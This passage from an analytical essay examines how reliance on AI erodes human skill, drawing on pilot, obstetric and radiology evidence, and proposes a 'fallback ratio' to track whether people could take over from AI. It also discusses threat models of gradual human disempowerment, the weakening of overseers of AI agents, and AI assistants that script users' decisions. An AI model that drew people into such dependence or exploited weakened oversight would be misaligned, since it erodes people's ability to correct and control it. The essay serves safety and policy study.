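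One researcher retained far more over a much longer period. In the late 1990s, he practised searching a screen for unfamiliar symbols in 74 hour-long sessions. *Two case studies of very long-term retention* (Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues, 2021) reports that after 22 years without practice, his first session was about as fast as his twelfth had been originally, and he soon approached his old best. His skill had plainly not gone back to zero, though this is one person and a narrow task, and he had occasionally seen the symbols in between.

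The grounding of airline crews in 2020 and 2021 was a much larger but less careful test. Training managers in Halldale's *CAT Leader Forum Skills Decay* thought that less than one full simulator session would restore an experienced pilot's handling after weeks or even months away. They were judging their own training, and their estimate covers only handling.

Incident reports are less reassuring. According to Fortune (2021), a researcher at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University found one report linked to a pilot's lack of proficiency in the eight months before March 2020 and ten in the following eight months. All of them involved landings. There were far fewer flights in the second period, so the rate rose even more than the count. However, pilots may also have become more likely to blame lack of practice once it was widely discussed.

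*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study for the FAA, compared eight airline pilots in current practice with eight who had been away for 6 to 12 months and eight who had been away for 12 to 24 months. On a simulated flight from Phoenix to Los Angeles, the pilots who had been away remembered the usual flight profiles and the local terrain. They had more trouble using the automation, such as finding the right page in the flight management computer or selecting the right autopilot mode. Pilots can therefore lose the skill of managing automation as well as the skill of flying without it.

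Eleven of the pilots who had been away returned five months later. Ten flew a stable approach, and the eleventh noticed that the aircraft was not ready to land and broke off the approach, which is the safe response. But half of all 24 pilots had entered a holding pattern incorrectly in the first test, with no clear difference between the groups. Without scores from when these pilots were flying regularly, no one can tell how much of their trouble was new.

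Pilots who were still learning may have lost more than these results suggest. EASA's *Safety Issue Report* (2021) warned that a long break can also stop people from developing new expertise. Self-study may not make up for this. *The role of self study in addressing competency decline among airline pilots* (2024), which surveyed 234 grounded pilots, found that not knowing how long the grounding would last made it hard to stay motivated to study.

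Evidence from people who gave up an AI tool is thinner. The Norwegian endoscopists showed no clear loss when researchers took their AI away, so they had nothing measurable to recover. The three radiologists who reread old scans seemed to recover within three months, and the Finnish accountants were clearly improving after about two years.

All these people still had some of their skill, and most had colleagues, manuals or instructors to help. Their recovery is a good reason to doubt that ordinary deskilling is permanent in individuals, but it does not show what happens when skill is close to zero, which is where Park and colleagues expect problems with recovery.

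### When the teachers have gone

The assumption that learning depends on existing skill makes more sense for an institution than for one person. If H is the share of staff who have a skill, it also determines how many people can teach it. Suppose each expert can train one newcomer every five years, and nobody retires. The number of experts then doubles every five years, so a profession that needs 1,000 experts would take about 17 years to rebuild from 100 and about 33 years from ten. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the last few experts matter much more than their share of the workforce suggests.

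Something similar happened in obstetrics without any automation. About 4 percent of babies are in the breech position, bottom or feet first, when they are due. In 2000, a large study, the Term Breech Trial, reported that caesarean section was safer for these babies than a planned vaginal birth. Hospitals quickly switched to caesareans. *Women's experiences of planning a vaginal breech birth in Australia* reports that, as a result, fewer people had expertise in vaginal breech births, and many clinicians finished their education with little or no experience of them.

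Critics later disputed the trial, and national guidelines again allowed vaginal breech birth for suitable patients, but the skill did not return. According to *Women's experiences of breech birth decision making*, many clinicians who want to offer vaginal breech birth cannot do so safely because they have had too little exposure to it. In an Australian study cited by *The Use of 360° VR Video, Educational Videos, and High‐Fidelity Physical Models*, only 48 percent of trainee obstetricians felt confident with these births.

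Hospitals still need the skill of vaginal breech delivery as a fallback, because some breech babies arrive before anyone can prepare for surgery. But trainees have few cases to learn from. *Learning Breech Birth in an Upright Position Is Influenced by Preexisting Experience* reports a caesarean rate above 80 percent for breech pregnancies. A hospital with 3,000 births a year would have about 120 breech babies and at most 24 vaginal breech births. If it had 12 trainees, each would attend about two a year, even if every mother and supervisor agreed to have a trainee there.

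The skill is recovering to some extent because a few specialist centres kept practising it. Other hospitals can send people there to train, or use videos and physical models. An institution without access to such a centre would have to relearn a lost skill from written records and trial and error, as the Finnish accountants partly did. That would be far more dangerous in a delivery room than in accounting.

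AI could cut off the supply of teachers more gradually if it does juniors' work and firms hire fewer of them as a result. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that today's productivity gains may therefore not outlast the experts who built their judgement before AI. This is a forecast, and firms could still change course, but their managers may see little reason to. In *The Capability Transfer*'s model, every figure a manager sees improves when a firm stops training juniors, because the harm comes later and appears in no account. By the time its last experts retire, such a firm may have nobody left who can teach new juniors.

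## Tracking fallback capacity as a sign of gradual loss of control

A company that has lost its last experts can usually hire some from elsewhere, unless every other company has lost theirs too. In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues made a related but much broader argument that people could lose most of their influence over the economy, culture and government through a long series of ordinary decisions to use AI, without any AI system seizing power.

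Companies and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people. A company needs workers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI could do most of this work, leaders would have less reason to care what people want. Competition would make the change hard to resist, because a company or country that kept people in charge might fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human control could be global and permanent, and could plausibly lead to human extinction.

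This forecast could be wrong in several ways. AI may not become good enough to replace people in nearly all these roles, or people may use the votes and laws they still have to change course. But they can do that only if they notice the problem in time. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux warns that there may be no clear moment at which people lose the ability to set their own direction.

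### Measures of influence and what they leave out

According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to estimate how much influence people have lost, prevent AI from gaining too much, and strengthen people's influence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists their research priorities: learning to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, looking for tipping points, and measuring which remedies work. It also suggests that studies following people or institutions over time might detect a loss before its worst effects, once somebody has defined it precisely.

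The LessWrong forum post *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that many proposed measures do not separate uses of AI that give people more power from uses that take it away. For example, how much people use AI is the easiest thing to track, but it counts a doctor who asks AI for a second opinion the same way as a doctor who signs whatever it writes.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes conversations in which an AI assistant wrote complete scripts for personal decisions and users seemed to follow them word for word. Signs of potential disempowerment became more common over time in data from user feedback, for unclear reasons. Records of conversations with AI do not show how well the same people would have decided without it.

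In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) measure who has the power to decide by counting *decisive coalitions*, groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. A coalition is minimal if removing any single member would make it no longer decisive.

Suppose a committee of five people approves loans by majority vote. Any three members can approve a loan, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all made up entirely of people. If AI systems take over two of the seats, there are still ten, but only one is made up entirely of people. If an AI system takes a third seat, the people can no longer approve a loan by themselves, and the three AI systems can outvote them.

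This method would detect a transfer of votes from people to AI, but it could miss a loss of ability. If all five members were still human but none could assess a loan without AI, the number of human coalitions would not change. Moon and Boudreaux do consider AI systems that influence people by controlling which options reach them. They also come close to calling for fallback capacity to be tracked when they recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require keeping the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge.

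Retained capacity shows whether people could still reverse a decision to delegate. Two banks could each let AI decide 90 percent of their loans, yet one might have enough trained staff to take over tomorrow while the other dismissed its trained staff years ago. A count of delegated decisions would be the same for both. The difference matters for judging whether a loss of control is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines disempowerment as permanent only when people have no realistic way to restore their influence.

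Removing the AI would not restore the second bank's capacity. *AI Debris* (2026) calls this lasting loss "capability debris", which can include people's lost confidence in their own judgement.

### Overseers of AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who supervise AI agents may lose the skills they need to supervise them. Agents are AI systems that carry out many steps by themselves and ask a person to approve some of them. The overseer has to follow the agent's plan, choice of tools and results, which often appear faster than anyone can read them.

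After approving many harmless steps, people stop paying close attention. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced programmers who trusted an agent to follow its plan and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time but give overseers less practice at examining the work. If developers then use the overseers' responses to train the next version of the agent, careless approvals could teach it that poor work is acceptable.

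Much of the evidence for this argument comes from older kinds of automation, from chatbots and from self-reports, so nobody knows how quickly people who oversee AI agents lose skill. Inattention can also look like lost skill, so a test should examine people when they are fresh and again after several hours of approving an agent's actions.

*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) gives another reason for caution, which is that people often do worse when they lose a useful tool, even if using it has not changed them. Someone who has always used a calculator for long division will be slower without it, but may be no worse at long division than before.

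They also found that the evidence for lower exam scores among pupils who practised mathematics with an open chatbot is weaker than it first appeared. The result is sensitive to the statistical method used to allow for the small number of groups in the experiment.

An average score can also hide a change in the errors people make. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues discuss medical trainees who had received advice from a biased AI. When the trainees later worked alone, they repeated its bias in some cases but were slightly more accurate in others, so a hospital that looked only at their overall accuracy could have missed the bias.

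During an outage, a hospital needs to know how much work its staff can do without the AI, whatever the reason for a poor unaided score. The reason matters later, when managers decide whether to offer more practice, change how people use the AI, or hire more staff.

### An indicator for one function

Singh and colleagues define a worker's skill as the share of a standard workload that the worker completes correctly without AI. An organisation can build on this idea to calculate how much of its necessary work people could do in an outage:

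fallback ratio = (people who pass an unaided test × unaided output per person) / work that must continue

A ratio of 1 means people could do all the necessary work. Output should be measured in the same test that sets the minimum accuracy, because people can work faster if they accept more errors.

A hypothetical group of hospitals uses AI to read scans. In the first year, 32 of its readers pass the test, and each reads 50 scans a day without AI. The hospitals need 2,000 scans read a day, so the ratio is 32 × 50 / 2,000, or 0.80. A few years later, only 24 readers pass, each reads 45 scans a day without AI, and the hospitals need 2,400 scans read a day. The ratio has fallen to 0.45.

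| | First test | Later test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readers who pass without AI | 32 | 24 |
| Scans per reader per day without AI | 50 | 45 |
| Scans needed per day | 2,000 | 2,400 |
| Fallback ratio | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Scans left unread each day in an outage | 400 | 1,320 |
| Extra readers needed to reach a ratio of 1 | 8 | 30 |
| Time to train them, at four every three months | 6 months | 2 years |

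About half the fall in the ratio comes from the smaller number of readers who pass, and less than a fifth from their slower work. The rest, almost a third, comes from growth in demand and involves no loss of skill. The hospitals should therefore publish all three numbers along with the ratio. If they employ 40 readers, retraining everyone who failed would raise the ratio only to 0.75, unless the readers also became faster.

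The ratio has fallen by almost half, but the daily backlog has more than tripled and the time to restore full capacity has quadrupled. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, point out that even quick relearning may take longer than an emergency allows. The restoration time should therefore be reported alongside the ratio, and it can be used with the reserve rule to calculate how much skill the hospitals should hold in advance.

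The ratio also depends heavily on which work "must continue". If the hospitals could postpone all routine scans and read only 1,000 urgent ones a day, the later ratio would be 1.08 instead of 0.45. The higher figure could be useful for a short outage and the lower one for a long outage. But the hospitals should decide which scans are urgent before the test, or managers could improve a bad result by classifying fewer scans as urgent.

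Equipment can also limit the ratio. The ratio was about 0.08 in the British flight-plan failure, partly because staff had too few terminals. In the hospital example, if only 20 workstations could display scans without the AI software, at most 20 readers could work at once, and the later ratio would be at most 0.38, assuming a single shift.

Somebody must also have the authority to take over. If only one manager may suspend the AI and that manager is on holiday, the hospitals have no effective fallback capacity until a replacement gets permission. Multiplying equipment, authority and skill into a single score would hide which one was missing, so it would be better to report them separately.

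### Doing the task, checking it and stopping the system

A person may be able to check a task without being able to do it, or stop a machine without being able to do or check its task. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between detecting an AI system's errors and taking over when it fails. It also describes a more demanding goal, in which people and AI together do better than either would alone. Stopping the system safely should be measured separately, because it may require different skills and equipment.

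| Ability | Test | Results to track |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doing the task | Work at normal volume without AI | Share of necessary work that people can do |
| Checking the AI | AI output with seeded errors | Errors caught, false alarms, and share of output that people can check |
| Stopping the AI safely | A drill on the system or a realistic copy | Time until the system is in a safe state, and any harm before then |

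If the 24 readers who passed the later test could each check 80 AI reports a day, they could check 1,920 of the 2,400, or 80 percent. Without the AI, they could read only 45 percent of the scans. They would still need to pass a test with seeded errors, because checking quickly doesn't help if they miss most of the mistakes.

A good result for one ability can be misleading if the others are weak. Almost anyone can learn to press an off switch, but knowing when to press it requires some ability to check the AI. Stopping the AI is safe only if the work can wait or somebody else can do it. A company can stop an AI that writes advertisements and lose little, but a hospital that stops an AI that reads emergency scans needs people who can read them right away.

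### Choosing functions and combining their scores

No government could test every task that people delegate to AI. UK financial regulators already require firms to identify their important services and decide how much disruption each can tolerate. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) proposes extending this system to AI. A firm would classify each use of AI by its importance and by whether it could be replaced by another AI, by a manual process or not at all.

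One of Shelby's examples is an AI assistant that answers customers' questions. The firm has a fallback as long as its contact centre has enough capable staff to take over. If managers gradually cut the centre's staff because the assistant works well, the fallback may remain in the firm's plans but no longer be usable. Shelby argues that a manual process counts as a fallback only if the firm staffs it, keeps the staff competent and practises using it.

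A list designed for banks would leave out some of the functions that matter most for loss of control. These probably include drafting laws, commanding armed forces and inspecting AI systems. A parliament could go a few weeks without AI by postponing new laws, but if its members and staff could no longer write or understand laws without AI, they would have lost more control than a bank with a weak contact centre.

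An average fallback ratio can hide a serious gap. Suppose a payment service has four stages with fallback ratios of 1.2, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.2. The average is 0.85, but every payment has to pass through all four stages, so the service could handle only 20 percent of its necessary work. When stages depend on one another, the lowest ratio is the right measure.

For a whole country, the lowest ratio is a poor summary because it depends partly on luck. If 20 functions all have a true ratio of 0.80 and each test has a typical error of 0.10, the lowest result will be about 0.61 on average. With five functions it would be about 0.68, so a government that added functions to its list would seem to be losing capacity. A better report would give the ratio for each function and the number that fall below a fixed minimum, using the same list every year.

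Individual results can also overstate fallback capacity if the same failure affects many organisations. Suppose two hospitals each need 500 scans read a day, and each has six readers who can read 50 scans apiece. Both plan to call the same four temporary readers in an outage, so each reports a ratio of 1. If both lose their AI at the same time, they have 16 readers between them and can read 800 of the 1,000 scans, a ratio of 0.8. A regulator would find this error only by counting readers across both hospitals.

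Shelby warns that many firms depend on the same few AI providers and that no firm can see how many others do too. A national indicator should therefore include at least one scenario in which a major provider fails everywhere. It should also specify whether people lose only the AI they normally use or every AI system, since the second is much harder.

### Making the tests hard to game

Announced tests alone would probably overstate fallback capacity, as the experiment with seeded breast scans suggests. A hospital could also run surprise tests by switching off its AI during a randomly chosen shift, with someone ready to switch it back on if patients were at risk. The difference between the announced and surprise results would give a rough estimate of how much worse people perform when they are inattentive or have to take over suddenly. Park and colleagues also recommend "fire drills", mainly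 to preserve skill, but the practice may make participants look better prepared than colleagues who did not take part, so it would help to select different people at random each time.

Organisations have several ways to improve their results without improving their staff:

- send only their best people to the test;
- repeat familiar cases until everyone knows them;
- lower the pass mark;
- count less of the work as necessary;
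- ignore people who secretly use AI.

An outside body could prevent most of this by choosing the participants, supervising the test and keeping some cases secret. If it had to change the pass mark, it could report results under both the old and new marks for a few years. The US nuclear regulator's change to its threshold for a White finding shows how easily a new threshold can make results from two periods hard to compare.

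Finding an independent examiner may be difficult. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* notes that the EU's AI Office has to draw much of its expertise from the companies it regulates. An AI company would want to show that its customers could still cope without it. Using AI to write and grade all the tests would also be unwise, because the examiners could lose the ability to judge the tests. The nuclear regulator's mix of self-run tests and outside inspection is a reasonable compromise.

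### What EU law requires of overseers

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classifies as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or medical devices. Under Article 14, as Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and override or reverse it. They must also stay alert to automation bias.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support. Authority matters because a skilled overseer without it cannot intervene. But Article 26 does not specify how to measure competence or how often to check whether people have lost skill. It requires no unaided test and sets no minimum score.

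An organisation must also suspend a system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk of the kind the Act defines. People may then have to do the system's work, but Article 26 does not require the organisation to show that enough people can do it. The article does require the organisation to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them. If the logs recorded overseers' decisions, they could show how often overseers overrode the AI. A fall in overrides would be hard to interpret, though, because the AI might be making fewer errors or the overseers might be missing more. Six months of logs would also be too short to reveal a decline that takes years.

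The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by EU product-safety laws. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could therefore introduce a high-risk credit-scoring system in November 2027 and avoid these duties as long as it left the design largely unchanged. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

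The same regulation weakened a separate duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Organisations now only have to take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy". Knowing how an AI system works is also different from being able to do its job. A recruiter might understand why a screening system makes mistakes and still be unable to assess 500 applications without it.

The Commission could fill part of the gap without new legislation, because the Act already calls for guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26. The guidelines could recommend testing overseers regularly without AI assistance and keeping the results for several years. The World Economic Forum article similarly proposes requiring people to show that they can override AI and to practice regularly without it.

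### When people cannot match the AI

Human takeover may be meaningless where AI is far better than people. The World Economic Forum article cites GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions on which experts score about 65 percent and the leading AI model scored about 94 percent by 2026. If engineers come to rely on AI for designs that no person could produce, testing whether they can produce them by hand would be a waste of time.

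People may not need to match the AI's performance in an outage. Emergency staff can keep a hospital running with slower and less accurate diagnoses, and a power company can run its grid less efficiently. The fallback ratio should therefore measure people against the minimum acceptable service, which may be much lower than what the AI normally provides. However, people may come to depend on the better service, which would raise the minimum. If a city has grown so large that its water system works only under AI control, the minimum is now more than people can provide on their own.

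For some functions, the ratio will be zero however much people practise. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that human oversight may sometimes be impossible. A zero does not show a loss if people never did the task, so an indicator of decline should record which functions people could perform at the start. For functions they could not perform, it would make more sense to track whether people can check the results or stop the system safely. Where they can do neither, the ability to take over other functions would give no protection.

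*Reframing AI Loss of Control* suggests that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI. Most airline passengers cannot fly, but they can choose another airline, and regulators can ground an unsafe one. Somebody must still be able to judge whether the aircraft is safe. If regulators relied entirely on AI for that judgement, passengers would have much less control than they seemed to have. This is a good reason to test regulators and inspectors before testing everyone who uses AI.

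### A second AI as the fallback

Another AI will often be a better backup than people. It can take over immediately, does not get out of practice and can handle the full workload. Shelby recommends designing software so that a firm can switch providers, which is a sensible way to protect against an outage at one of them.

The benefit depends on whether the two systems fail for different reasons. If each is down on 1 percent of days and their failures are independent, both will be down on about one day in 10,000. If instead one in five failures of the first system also disables the second, perhaps because they share a data centre, both will be down on about one day in 500. In the British flight-plan failure, the backup shut down within seconds of the main system.

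Two AI systems can also make the same mistake while both are still running, and there may be no warning when they do. If they disagree, someone needs enough skill to judge which is right. People make correlated mistakes too, but an AI is less likely to share its mistakes with a person than with another AI trained on similar data.

A second AI can keep a service running when the first one fails, but it does not help people take back the decisions they have delegated. A country with five excellent AI systems and no capable officials would be well protected against outages but unable to govern without AI. An indicator of gradual loss of control should therefore count AI backups separately from people who can do the work.

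### People who could act but do not

A skilled person may still refuse to take over. A commenter on the LessWrong post points out that overseers may fail to respond because they fear legal liability, or may correctly identify a failure but respond too slowly. Margondai and colleagues predict that people who depend on AI for long enough will come to prefer depending on it. This is a theory, and they have not measured how often it happens. However, METR's trouble finding programmers willing to work without AI suggests that this preference already exists in some jobs.

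Organisations can also give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, which Gaube and colleagues say creates an illusion of human control. An employee who must approve an AI's decisions, but would miss every deadline if they examined them, has formal authority that they cannot use in practice.

These problems make the fallback ratio an upper limit on what people would do. A better drill would include the decision to take over. Examiners could plant a serious fault, then record how many overseers suspended the AI, how long they took and whether a manager reversed their decision. If most overseers recognised the fault but left the system running, more training in reading scans would not help, but clearer rules on liability might. Margondai and colleagues propose that overseers should bear full responsibility only after they have shown they can take over. Until then, they would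 share it with the AI's developers and the organisation using it.

An overseer might also be right not to act. If the AI usually makes better decisions, frequent overrides would do more harm than good, so a drill should include cases where the AI is correct and count unnecessary suspensions against the overseer.

### The cost of keeping people able

Keeping people in practice reduces output, and sometimes quality. Singh and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people working with AI often did worse than the better of the two alone, especially when the AI was stronger. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) uses the same formula as Singh and colleagues to estimate that people would need to do 92 percent of the work in radiology and 75 percent in software development to keep their skill constant. A hospital could then leave only 8 percent of its scans to AI, and would gain very little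 from it.

Those estimates are too high wherever people can practise without waiting for the AI to fail, as radiologists can on archived scans. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes sending people some tasks that AI could do, and giving junior staff the ones just beyond their current ability. This would reduce output somewhat, but junior staff would learn more from each of these tasks than from one chosen at random.

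Measuring the skill costs much less than maintaining it. Testing all 40 of the hospital group's readers for two days a year would take 80 of their roughly 8,800 working days, or 0.9 percent, and the group would also have to pay for the cases and examiners. Raising the ratio from 0.45 to 1 would mean training 30 more readers and keeping them in practice, which might cost more than the protection is worth. The group could instead protect only its urgent scans, for which the ratio is already 1.08, and accept a long delay for the rest.
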